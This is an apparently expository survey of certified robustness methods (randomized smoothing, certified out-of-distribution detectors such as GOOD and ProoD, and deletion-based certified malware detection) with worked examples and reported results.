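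Kumar and colleagues tested both bounds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with Cohen's networks, at noise levels of 0.25 and 0.50. They plotted certified accuracy against radius for several confidence thresholds. The bound that uses the distribution certified clearly more images, for example at radius 0.25. To check that the gain did not come from a loose estimate of the mean, they also computed the simple bound on CIFAR-10 from the observed mean, with no allowance for sampling error. The simple bound still did worse in most cases.

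*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) extends the idea to networks that predict a quantity. It uses summary statistics of the outputs under noise, such as the mean and variance, to certify that the smoothed output stays within a tolerance of its current value.

### Threshold first or average first

Suppose 45% of the noisy copies score 1.0, 55% score 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. Averaging the scores gives 0.615, so the result is "above". If each copy is compared with the threshold first and the majority wins, the result is "below", because only 45% of the copies are above the threshold.

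Each rule has its own certificate. Leaving sampling error aside, the simple bound proves that the average stays above 0.5 for attacks smaller than 0.29σ, and the bound that uses the distribution extends this to 0.44σ. The majority vote for "below" cannot change for attacks smaller than 0.13σ. Within that smaller radius, the two rules provably give opposite decisions on the same input, so a certificate for the average gives no guarantee to a developer who deploys the vote.

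The vote and the average give different results because the vote depends on the median score. More than half of the copies exceed a threshold exactly when the median does, and here the median is 0.3. *Detection as Regression* (2020) smooths a network with the median, or another percentile, instead of the mean. Extreme scores can shift the mean a lot, and the mean may be a value the network never outputs, like 0.615 here, while a percentile is always one of the network's actual outputs.

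The certificate for a median uses percentiles of the scores around the original input. After an attack of size 0.5σ, the new median lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles. In the example these are 0.3 and 1.0, so the median might jump from one to the other. The bound doesn't require the score to have a limited range, so it works for unbounded outputs such as logits, for which the simple bound on the mean gives no guarantee.

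### Classifiers that may answer "uncertain"

In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) apply a confidence threshold to each noisy copy before the vote. If the base classifier's uncertainty about a copy reaches a threshold θ, the copy counts as a vote for "uncertain"; otherwise it counts as a vote for the predicted class. The uncertainty measure can be how low the top probability is, how small its lead over the runner-up is, or the entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. The smoothed classifier returns the answer with the most votes, which can be "uncertain".

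Here "uncertain" is itself an answer, and an attacker may try to cause it. The abstentions in the previous section are different because they happen when the sample is too small to settle the vote.

Let p_A be the share of confident votes for the winning class A, p_v the share of "uncertain" votes, and p_B the share of confident votes for the strongest other class. Däubener and colleagues define two radii:

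- R_CC = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(the larger of p_v and p_B)), for a consistent and confident prediction
- R_NCL = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A + p_v) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), for no confident label change

| Change in the answer | Within R_CC | Within R_NCL |
|---|---|---|
| From A to "uncertain" | excluded | permitted |
| From A to a confident B | excluded | excluded, according to the paper |

R_CC matters when a forced abstention is harmful, and R_NCL matters when a wrong answer is the main danger, as with a misread stop sign. If the classifier labels 70% of the copies A and 10% B, and is uncertain about the other 20%, then R_CC is 0.68σ and R_NCL is 1.28σ.

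The option to abstain can even enlarge the radius within which the answer stays the same. Without it, the network would have to assign the 20% of uncertain copies to some class. If it assigned them all to B, A would lead by 70% to 30% and the ordinary radius would be 0.52σ, less than R_CC. If it assigned them all to A, the ordinary radius would be 1.28σ. The ideal network is therefore confident on the predicted class's side of the boundary and uncertain on the runner-up's side.

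The guarantee for R_NCL fails for the rule the paper describes. The proof shows only that A and "uncertain" together get more votes than B, so B can still get more votes than either one alone. Suppose the input is a single number, and the network is confident in A up to 0.52σ above it, uncertain from there to 1.28σ, and confident in B beyond that. The shares at the original input are 70%, 20% and 10%, as before. If the input increases by 1.2σ, A has 25% of the votes, "uncertain" has 28% and B has 47%, so the system confidently returns B although the change is smaller than R_NCL. A stays ahead of B only for increases of up to 0.90σ.

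A stricter rule restores the guarantee. If the system acts on a label only when that label has more than half of all votes, counting uncertain votes in the total, it cannot act on B while A and "uncertain" together have more votes than B. This rule reduces the radius within which the system is certain to keep acting on A, from 0.68σ to 0.52σ in the example.

Däubener and colleagues measured the radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with existing networks, and set θ so that abstaining reduced accuracy by at most 1% on separate validation images. When they used the lead over the runner-up as the uncertainty measure, R_NCL was on average 7% to 21% larger than the ordinary radius, depending on the network, while R_CC was 1% to 14% smaller. The gains in R_NCL apply only to a system that uses the stricter rule.

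With entropy as the measure, R_CC was larger than the ordinary radius for 0.6% to 8.2% of correctly classified images. The two were equal for most ImageNet images because almost none of the noisy copies were uncertain.

The largest losses came from a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to be less confident on unfamiliar images. At radius 0.8, ordinary smoothing certified 23.67% of test images, but R_CC reached 0.8 for only 14.00%. An operator can always raise R_NCL by making the network abstain more often, but this also makes it easier for an attacker to force abstentions and leaves more cases for people to handle.

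### Keeping confidence scores in order

Some systems rank answers by confidence so that people check the least certain ones first. A bound on how far any score can move gives a guarantee about this ranking.

If no attack can move any score by more than γ, two answers whose scores differ by more than 2γ will keep their order. With γ = 0.05, scores of 0.80 and 0.65 keep their order because the worst attack brings them to 0.75 and 0.70. Scores of 0.80 and 0.72 may swap, since the first can fall to 0.75 while the second rises to 0.77. A score compared with a fixed threshold only needs to be more than γ away from it, because the threshold does not move.

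Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, call this a uniform certificate and test whether real confidence measures could satisfy it. They studied four models that answer questions about images, using three sets of questions and seven confidence measures. The measures included the probability of the answer's words and probes, which are small networks that estimate from the model's internal state whether its answer is correct. Their attack lowers the confidence of correct answers and raises that of wrong ones. It changes each pixel by at most 8/255 and must leave the whole answer unchanged.

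Rankings are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for random scores. In each of the twelve combinations of model and question set, the median AUROC of the seven measures was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack and 0.09 or lower under attack. The attacked measures therefore almost always ranked wrong answers above correct ones.

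A uniform certificate would guarantee that the AUROC under attack is at least the share of correct–wrong answer pairs in which the correct answer originally scored more than 2γ higher. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used this bound to calculate, for each measure, the largest γ at which the guaranteed AUROC still exceeds what the answer's wording alone would achieve. These limits ranged from 0.002 to 0.120.

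A single answer whose score moves further than the limit refutes the certificate, and the attack produced such answers in 83 of 84 cases. In the remaining case, the measure ranked answers less well than the wording did even without an attack, so no γ could have been useful. Scores usually moved far past the limit. For one probe the limit was 0.096, but the attack moved scores by 0.318 on average and by as much as 0.997. Because these answers are counterexamples, a tighter proof method could not make the certificate hold.

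Training the probes to resist the attack did not help enough. For one model, the most accurate version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on unaltered images and 0.061 under attack. Stronger training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered it to 0.629 on unaltered images, because the probe became stable by ignoring the information that had made it useful.

Randomized smoothing provides a uniform bound that is far too weak here. The Gaussian bound limits the fall in the mean of any score between 0 and 1 to 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1. For r = 0.5σ this is about 0.20, which preserves the order of pairs whose scores are more than 0.40 apart. But a change of 8/255 to every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image is an ℓ2 distance of about 12. To keep γ below 0.12 at that distance, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 40 times the difference between black and white. Khanmohammadi and colleagues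 tried much weaker smoothing on a few combinations, and it failed when they aimed the attack at the smoothed score.

The uniform certificate is sufficient but not necessary for a useful ranking. In one of the 84 cases, the attack moved scores by 0.027 on average, below the limit of 0.040, but the scores of 23% of the answers moved by more than the limit, so the certificate failed. The AUROC under attack was still 0.520, and this was the only case where it was above chance.

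### Certified confidence and calibrated confidence

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right, so that 80% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A certificate only limits how far the score can move when the input is perturbed. The classifier from the first section, which always returns the same class with a score of 0.75, has a perfect confidence certificate at every radius, however often it is wrong. Kumar and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee calibration.

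An attack can make a calibrated classifier miscalibrated without changing any of its predicted labels. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, changes of up to 2/255 per pixel raised the calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23% while every predicted label stayed the same.

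Certificates on individual scores still allow similar damage. If ten predictions each have a confidence of 0.8 and eight are correct, the calibration error is zero. For attacks of up to 0.5σ, the simple bound keeps each score between 0.63 and 0.91. An attacker who knows which predictions are correct could push the scores of the eight correct ones down toward 0.63 and those of the two wrong ones up toward 0.91. If the scores reach these limits, the calibration error rises to about 0.475, although all ten certificates hold.

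Emde and colleagues therefore combine the individual certificates into bounds on the whole set of predictions. One bound covers the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The score is highest when confidence is at its lower bound for every correct prediction and at its upper bound for every wrong one. In the example, this raises the Brier score from 0.16 to at most 0.27.

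The worst calibration error is harder to compute because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into a different group. Emde and colleagues include the assignment to groups in the optimisation and solve it numerically, which gives an approximation rather than a proven bound. Both calculations require the true labels, so an operator can run them on a test set but not on new, unlabelled inputs.

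## A detector of unfamiliar inputs with a bounded confidence score

A network trained on CIFAR-10 divides its probability among ten classes, whatever image it receives. None of these classes is for chimpanzees, so the network may confidently give a chimpanzee one of its ten labels. Many systems therefore accept the label only if the confidence, which is the highest class probability, exceeds a threshold t. Otherwise, they reject the image as unlike the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. After a rejection, the system can send the image to a person or switch a machine to a safe state.

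With ten classes, confidence cannot fall below 0.1, its value when all classes are equally likely. Developers often use outlier exposure to bring confidence on unfamiliar images close to this minimum. They also train the network on a large collection of unrelated images and penalise it for assigning some classes higher probabilities than others on those images.

An attacker who wants the system to act on an unfamiliar image has to push the system's confidence above t. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) shows that outlier exposure offers little protection against this. A network trained with outlier exposure gave a photograph of a chimpanzee low confidence, but changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, or about two and a half brightness levels, made it overconfident. The paper's own method, GOOD, provides a provable upper limit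 on confidence. For the same photograph and range of changes, the limit is 0.227, so at t = 0.5 no such change can get the photograph accepted.

### From score differences to a limit on confidence

GOOD computes the limit in four steps:

1. Use IBP to find a range for every neuron in the last hidden layer when each pixel can move by up to ε.
2. For every pair of classes k and l, merge the subtraction of their logits into the last layer. This gives an upper bound D(k, l) on the lead of k over l.
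3. Insert these bounds into the softmax formula, which turns logits into probabilities. The probability of k is 1/(1 + Σ e^(−lead over l)), summed over the other classes. It rises with every lead, so it cannot exceed 1/(1 + Σ e^(−D(k, l))).
4. Repeat this for every class and take the largest result, because any class will do for the attacker.

If there are ten classes and no class can lead any other by more than D, the limit is 1/(1 + 9e^(−D)).

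| Largest possible lead | Limit on confidence | Result at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.155 | certifies rejection |
| 2.0 | 0.45 | certifies rejection |
| 3.0 | 0.69 | no guarantee |

With 10 classes, the limit reaches 0.5 at a lead of ln 9, about 2.20. With 100 classes, the lead must be about 4.60, because the probability is spread over more classes.

An attack may not be able to reach the limit of 0.69, because IBP's ranges may be too wide and the leads may not all peak for the same altered image.

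### Training on the limit

During training, Bitterwolf and colleagues use a simpler limit, e^D/K, where D is the largest lead bound and K is the number of classes. At D = 3 and K = 10 this is 2.0, which is too high to constrain a probability, but both limits are lowest when all the logits are equal. Because D can be enormous early in training, the loss for each unfamiliar image is ln(D²/2 + 1), which grows slowly when D is large. Familiar images get the ordinary classification loss.

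For CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar training images included some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence on these also lowered confidence on familiar images. A variant called GOOD80 therefore applies the worst-case loss only to the 80% of unfamiliar images in each batch where that loss is lowest, while GOOD100 applies it to all of them.

Certifying low confidence on unfamiliar images reduces accuracy much less than certifying labels does. On CIFAR-10, GOOD80 classified 90.1% of test images correctly, the same as an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture. But IBP works best on fairly shallow networks, and deeper ones reach about 95%.

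### Moving the proof into a separate network

ProoD, which Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) introduced in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, leaves the classifier uncertified. A small second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability q that an image is familiar. If c is the classifier's probability for a class, the system's final probability for that class is

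p = q × c + (1 − q)/K

The formula applies equally to all classes, so the classifier's top class doesn't change. On CIFAR-10, ProoD's accuracy was 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary classifier.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which an attacker raises the classifier's confidence c to 1. Even then, the combined confidence cannot exceed 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × q, where K is the number of classes, so IBP only has to bound the detector's output q from above. With ten classes, the limit is 0.28 if q is at most 0.2, and certifying rejection at a threshold of t = 0.5 requires q to stay below 0.444.

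Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator on unaltered familiar images and on the worst-case bounds for unfamiliar ones. This makes q low in general, which can impair detection when nobody is attacking. They compensate by adding a constant to the discriminator's logit, which weakens the guarantee. On CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the odds that an image is familiar by about 20. An upper bound of 0.1 on q becomes 0.69, and the limit on confidence rises from 0.19 to 0.72.

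ProoD also limits confidence far from the training data, where ordinary ReLU networks assign almost all the probability to one label. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights and receives only nonnegative values from the ReLUs before it. As an input moves away in a fixed direction and these values grow, the discriminator's output falls without limit. Under a mild condition, q then approaches zero and confidence approaches 1/K.

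### Ordinary, attacked and guaranteed detection

Both papers measure detection by AUROC, which they call AUC: how often a familiar image gets a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. The attacked AUC uses the highest confidence an attack finds within ε of each unfamiliar image, and the guaranteed AUC uses the proven upper bound on that confidence. The true worst-case AUC lies between the two.

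The first three rows come from Bitterwolf and colleagues, and the others from Meinke and colleagues, who retrained GOOD on the same unfamiliar images as ProoD. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, none of which overlap with CIFAR-10's. All AUCs are percentages.

| Detector | Familiar | Unfamiliar | ε | Ordinary | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
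| GOOD100 | MNIST digits | clothing | 0.3 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.0 |
| GOOD100 | MNIST digits | letters | 0.3 | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |
| GOOD100 | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| GOOD80 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 76.7 | 57.1 | 47.1 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 89.8 | 46.8 | 46.1 |
| GOOD80 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.01 | 90.8 | 76.8 | 43.4 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.01 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |
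| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 76.6 | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| ProoD | ImageNet animals | flowers | 0.01 | 96.9 | 58.0 | 57.5 |

A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure alone had AUCs of 91.1% on CIFAR-100 and 97.3% on SVHN without attacks, but attacks reduced both to below 1%.

ProoD's attacked and guaranteed AUCs differ by at most 1.4 points on the main test sets, so a tighter verifier could barely raise the guarantee. Where the guaranteed AUC is low, the detector really is weak under attack. For GOOD100 on letters, the two AUCs differ by 50 points, so the bounds are loose or a better attack exists.

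### The guarantee at a fixed threshold

AUC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses one. Suppose 60% of familiar images have a confidence of 0.99 and the rest have 0.6, while every unfamiliar image has a proven upper bound of 0.8 on its confidence. The guaranteed AUC is 60%. At a threshold of 0.9, the system is guaranteed to reject every unfamiliar image, but it also rejects 40% of the familiar ones. At a threshold of 0.55, it accepts all the familiar images and has no certificate for any unfamiliar one.

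ProoD is close to the second case. Meinke and colleagues set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar images, and counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts:

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Accepted, unaltered | Accepted under attack | Not certified as rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 48.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet animals | flowers | 18.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

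A detector can thus have a guaranteed AUC of 57.5% for flowers and still have a threshold at which the attack succeeds on every image. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no current method, including theirs, can give useful guarantees at such a threshold.

The discriminator does better on its own, certifiably rejecting 34.8% of the flowers when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the animal pictures. An operator could keep this guarantee by rejecting an image whenever either the discriminator's score or the combined confidence is too low. The system would still accept at least 90% of familiar images, since each test rejects 5% of them.

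In the original GOOD80 network for CIFAR-10, average confidence was 0.641 on familiar images and 0.231 on CIFAR-100 images, but the average proven upper limit on confidence for the CIFAR-100 images was 0.644. Any threshold low enough to accept most familiar images is therefore likely to leave many unfamiliar ones without a certificate.

The SVHN network does much better. Its limits for CIFAR-10 images averaged 0.145, and no limit can be below 0.1. If 12% of the images had limits of 0.5 or more, the average would be at least 0.148, so GOOD100 certifies rejection at t = 0.5 for more than 88% of the images. Similarly, the average confidence of 0.915 on house numbers means that the same threshold accepts more than 82% of them. This is a strong guarantee about decisions, although house numbers are easy to tell from photographs of animals and vehicles.

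### No protection for familiar images

The guaranteed AUC assumes that an attacker alters only unfamiliar images. Meinke and colleagues leave familiar images unperturbed in both training and evaluation. They reason that robustness around familiar images is known to reduce accuracy, and that some altered familiar images are so atypical that a detector should arguably reject them.

The certificate can therefore prove that an attacker cannot turn a rejection into an acceptance, but it doesn't rule out the reverse. An attacker might lower the confidence of ordinary images until the system rejects them, which could overload human reviewers or repeatedly force a machine into its safe state. An attacker might also change a familiar image's label while keeping the confidence high.

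The certificate also cannot confirm an acceptance. The proven limit is never lower than the image's own confidence, so if the system accepts an image, the limit is above t as well. An operator who receives a possibly altered image can certify only a rejection. If the proven limit is below t, the system would also have rejected the original. To show that an accepted image was not altered from one the system would have rejected, the operator would need a lower bound on confidence. GOOD and ProoD do not train for such a bound, and ProoD's large classifier would make it hard to compute.

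Tests on ATOM, an uncertified detector trained to resist attacks only on unfamiliar images, show how serious this can be. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) measured an AUC of 98.3% without attacks, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. The AUC fell to 44.7% when they attacked the unfamiliar images with perturbations of up to 8/255, to 15.6% when they attacked the familiar ones, and to 6.7% when they attacked both.

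### Larger perturbations and later detectors

Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticise earlier defences for assuming very small perturbations or not attacking familiar images. Their main comparisons cover uncertified detectors, but both criticisms also apply to GOOD and ProoD, which use ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10. They argue that a perturbation of 8/255, about three times as large, still does not change what an image shows.

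Their own detector, ATD, trains on attacked images, both familiar and unfamiliar, and on artificial outliers from a generator. At an attack radius of 8/255, its AUC on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight sets of unfamiliar images, was 86.2% when only the unfamiliar images were attacked and 69.3% when both kinds were. Meinke and colleagues tested GOOD80 at the same radius, attacking only the unfamiliar images. Its AUC under attack was 51.6% on CIFAR-100 and 74.3% on SVHN, and its guaranteed AUC was 37.5% and 38.6%, respectively.

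ATD appears more robust, but the two evaluations used different images and attacks, and ATD's figures are unproven. Later attacks have sharply lowered such figures before. ATOM's developers reported almost perfect detection at 8/255, but Meinke and colleagues then reduced the AUC of ATOM's published CIFAR-10 network to 14.4% on CIFAR-100 with changes of only 0.01. GOOD80's guaranteed figures are lower, but no attack within the certified range can reduce them.

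Later work has not closed the gap between the two approaches. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), still names GOOD and ProoD as its examples of certified detectors. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses small perturbations to detect unfamiliar images, because their scores fall more easily than those of familiar images. Adversarial training improves this detector considerably, but the detector has no certificate.

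Randomized smoothing can also provide a certificate. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) combines a diffusion denoiser, a standard detector and ProoD's certified discriminator in a system called DISTRO. The paper reports that DISTRO's detection measures were on average about 13% better than those of earlier approaches on CIFAR-10 and 5% better on CIFAR-100.

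They also prove an ℓ2 limit on the confidence of any smoothed classifier. If the smoothed confidence p is above 0.5, no change to the input smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can raise it above p + 0.80 × Φ⁻¹(p). This limit is always above 0.5, so it never certifies rejection at t = 0.5. An image with a confidence of 0.3, which the system should reject, does not meet the theorem's condition. At p = 0.6 the limit is 0.80, which certifies rejection at t = 0.9, but from about p = 0.66 the limit exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

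The Gaussian upper bound from the previous section, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), is tighter here and holds for any p. At p = 0.6 and the largest radius in Franco and colleagues' theorem, it gives 0.69 instead of 0.80. At p = 0.3, it certifies rejection at t = 0.5 for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.52σ. But changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55, so covering all the perturbations that GOOD and ProoD consider would require noise with σ of about 1.06, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

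## A malware detector whose threshold is moved

Malware authors want a detector to let malicious programs through and have little reason to make it flag harmless ones. A smoothed detector can certify both decisions. Its operator can move the threshold to increase the certified radius for one decision, but this reduces the radius for the other.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) studies such a detector. The detector makes many copies of a file, deletes most of the bytes in each copy at random, and uses a neural network to classify what remains as malicious or benign. The file's score is the share of copies classified as malicious, and the detector flags the file if the score exceeds a threshold t.

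### Why deleting bytes covers every kind of edit

Gaussian noise does not suit program files. A byte is a code, so adding 0.3 to it has no meaning. Inserting one byte at the start of a file also shifts all the others. Huang and colleagues therefore measure the size of an attack by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another.

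Suppose the detector makes copies of a file, deletes each byte in each copy with probability p, and votes "malicious" on a share μ of the copies. An attacker then replaces r bytes of the file.

1. Delete the same randomly chosen positions from the original file and the altered one.
2. With probability pʳ, the deletions remove all the replaced bytes. The two copies are then identical and get the same vote.
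3. The votes can differ on at most a share 1 − pʳ of the copies, which gives the guarantee:

vote share after the attack ≥ μ − (1 − pʳ)

If the attacker inserts r bytes instead, the random deletions again remove all of them with probability pʳ and leave an ordinary noisy copy of the original. The vote share is then at least pʳμ, which is never lower than the first bound. For deleted bytes, the same argument applies with the original and altered files swapped. Huang and colleagues prove that replacing bytes is the worst case for their bound, so the guarantee holds for any mixture of r edits.

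*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) splits a file into consecutive chunks and gives each chunk one vote. Overwriting a stretch of bytes can change only the votes of the chunks it touches, but inserting a single byte shifts the contents of every later chunk.

With deletion noise, the certified radius depends on the margin m, the distance between the vote share and the threshold:

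r = ln(1 − m) / ln p, rounded down

At a deletion rate of 99.5% and t = 0.5, a file with 90% "malicious" votes has a margin of 0.4 and stays flagged after any 101 edits. If the attacker can only insert bytes, the stronger bound raises this to 117 insertions. A unanimous vote gives a radius of 138, the largest possible at these settings.

Huang and colleagues compute the lower confidence bound on the vote share from 4,000 copies and accept a 5% chance of error per certificate, compared with 0.1% in the ImageNet experiments. The stricter level would reduce the certified radius only slightly, since a file whose 4,000 copies all agree gets a radius of 137 bytes at either level.

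### Accuracy when most of the file is missing

The base classifier is MalConv, a convolutional network that reads up to 2 MB of a program's raw bytes. Huang and colleagues trained it on files with randomly deleted bytes and tested it on two collections of Windows programs. Sleipnir2 combines malware from a public repository with benign programs from a Windows 7 installation, and its test set has about 14,000 files. VTFeed comes from two weeks of submissions to the scanning service VirusTotal in 2020. Its malicious files were flagged by at least 40 of 68 antivirus products and its benign files by none, so files flagged by 1 to 39 products are excluded.

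| Dataset | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | – |
| | 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| | 97% | 97.4% | 22 |
| | 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | – |
| | 97% | 92.1% | 22 |
| | 99% | 86.9% | 68 |

All these results use a threshold of t = 0.5. At deletion rates up to 99.5%, the median certified radius is within one byte of the largest possible, so it reflects the deletion rate more than the quality of the detector. At a deletion rate of 99.5% on Sleipnir2, 91% of test files were correctly classified and certified for 128 edits.

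At this rate, each copy of a one-megabyte file keeps about 5,000 bytes, but about 99% of the bytes appear at least once across 1,000 copies. Huang and colleagues suggest that the signs of malware may also be repetitive, or may survive deletion as byte frequencies do. Accuracy falls much more on VTFeed, by 12 points at a deletion rate of 99%, so the Sleipnir2 result may not hold for other collections.

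Accuracy also doesn't show which errors increase. With false alarms held at 0.5% of benign files, the ordinary detector missed 1.8% of the malware in Sleipnir2, and the smoothed detector with 99.5% deletion missed 6.8%.

An alternative to deletion is masking, which replaces bytes with a "hidden" symbol. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, note that masking works on both discrete and continuous data. But masking leaves every remaining byte in its original position, so its certificate covers only substitutions. When Huang and colleagues deleted or masked the same share of bytes, deletion had higher certified accuracy at every radius, even though its certificate also covers insertions and deletions.

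Little of this advantage comes from the bounds themselves. At the same vote share, deletion's bound is slightly better than masking's, but for a file of 250,000 bytes and 137 substitutions they differ by about 0.0001. Training probably matters more. The network learned more slowly from masked files and ended with a higher loss, and each pass through the data took about five times as long because masking, unlike deletion, doesn't shorten the files.

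At a fixed deletion rate of 99.5%, a 10,000-byte file keeps about 50 bytes and a 2 MB file keeps about 10,000. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with length so that roughly the same number of elements remains. This requires a new proof, because an edit that changes a file's length also changes its deletion rate. On four text classification tasks, the method raised the mean certified radius by an average of more than 50%, with little loss of accuracy. The paper does not test it on malware.

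### One set of votes, two thresholds

For a fixed network and set of votes, lowering t increases the margin of every file already flagged, which lengthens its certificate. It reduces the margin of every file that stays unflagged, which shortens its certificate. Similarly, in the Gaussian threshold formula, lowering t from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 1.28σ to the radius of every input already above the threshold and subtracts 1.28σ from the radius of every input that stays below it.

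With deletion noise, the change depends on the vote share. The table shows three example files at a deletion rate of 99.5%, without accounting for sampling error.

| "Malicious" votes | t = 0.5 | t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | flagged, 101 bytes | flagged, 321 bytes |
| 30% | not flagged, 44 bytes | flagged, 44 bytes |
| 2% | not flagged, 130 bytes | not flagged, 16 bytes |

With the lower threshold, the detector now flags the file with 30% of the votes as malware. If the file is actually harmless, this is a false alarm, and the certificate guarantees that no set of 44 edits can remove it.

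### The threshold experiment

To measure the trade-off without extra false alarms, Huang, Marchant and colleagues also adjusted a second threshold. MalConv scores each copy, and the copy counts as a "malicious" vote only if its score reaches this second threshold. Each time they changed t, they reset the second threshold so that the whole system flagged 0.5% of benign files. The results are for Sleipnir2 at 99.5% deletion.

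| Threshold t | Median radius, malicious files | Largest possible radius for "flagged" | Median radius, benign files | Missed malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 | 138 | 137 | 6.8% |
| 10% | 455 | 459 | 20 | 6.8% |
| 5% | 578 | 597 | 10 | 6.6% |
| 1% | 582 | 918 | 1 | 7.1% |
| 0.5% | 506 | 1,057 | 0 | 6.9% |

Lowering t from 50% to 5% more than quadrupled the median radius for malicious files, but reduced it from 137 bytes to 10 for benign files. Both error rates stayed almost the same.

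Lowering the vote threshold t below 5% is a poor trade-off. Going from 5% to 1% increased the radius for malicious files by 4 bytes but reduced the radius for benign files from 10 bytes to 1. At 0.5%, the radius for malicious files fell as well. It would have risen if the votes had stayed the same, but they changed because the inner threshold had changed. When a few votes are enough to flag a file, the criterion for each vote must be stricter to avoid false alarms, so real malware also receives fewer votes. The radius formula implies that the lower bound on the vote share of a typical malicious file was about 0.995 at t = 5%, 0.956 at 1% and 0.926 at 0.5%.

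The false positive rate is slightly optimistic because the inner threshold was tuned on the same test files used to produce the results. Even if the rate were exactly 0.5%, a scanner would raise 5,000 false alarms for every million harmless files it checked.

### Which files the longer radius protects

Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* that many security problems need certificates for only one class. Spammers try to make spam look legitimate, never the reverse, and the same holds for malware and financial fraud. A malware detector therefore gains little from large certified radii for benign files, unless an attacker wants to get someone else's harmless program blocked. Lowering the threshold weakens the detector's guarantee against that attack.

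If a malicious test file's longer radius, the "flagged" one, is 578 bytes, no attacker can get it past the detector with 578 or fewer edits. The share of malicious test files with at least this radius estimates how much malware in general the detector would still catch under such attacks.

This guarantee does not cover an individual file that the detector has let through. Covering one requires a "not flagged" certificate around the received file, and lowering the threshold reduces that certificate's radius. At t = 5%, the typical benign file is certified only to be more than 10 edits from any flagged file.

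Pfrommer and colleagues build the asymmetry into the network. Their score is a convex function of simple features of the input, so its graph lies on or above its tangent planes. The slope at the input therefore limits how far the score can fall nearby, but not how far it can rise. Dividing the margin by this slope, and by a constant for the features, gives a certified radius for "flagged" without sampling. The method gives no matching certificate for the other class. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) also proposes an architecture that guarantees robustness.

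When a classifier has more than two classes, its operator may care about only some errors. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) certifies only that the prediction won't change to a harmful class. In its example with images of cats, the certified radius exceeded the ordinary one by more when fewer classes were harmful.

### Reporting a radius with its false positive rate

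A developer can increase the certified radius for malware just by lowering the threshold t. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, the system flags everything and has an infinite radius but zero accuracy on harmless inputs. A median radius of 578 bytes could therefore come from a useful detector or from one that blocks a third of all harmless programs.

Readers need the false positive rate as well as the threshold, because t = 5% affects a network that often votes "malicious" differently from one that rarely does. They also need the share of malware that the system both detects and certifies at the stated radius, because a median certified radius may not reflect the files that the detector misses.

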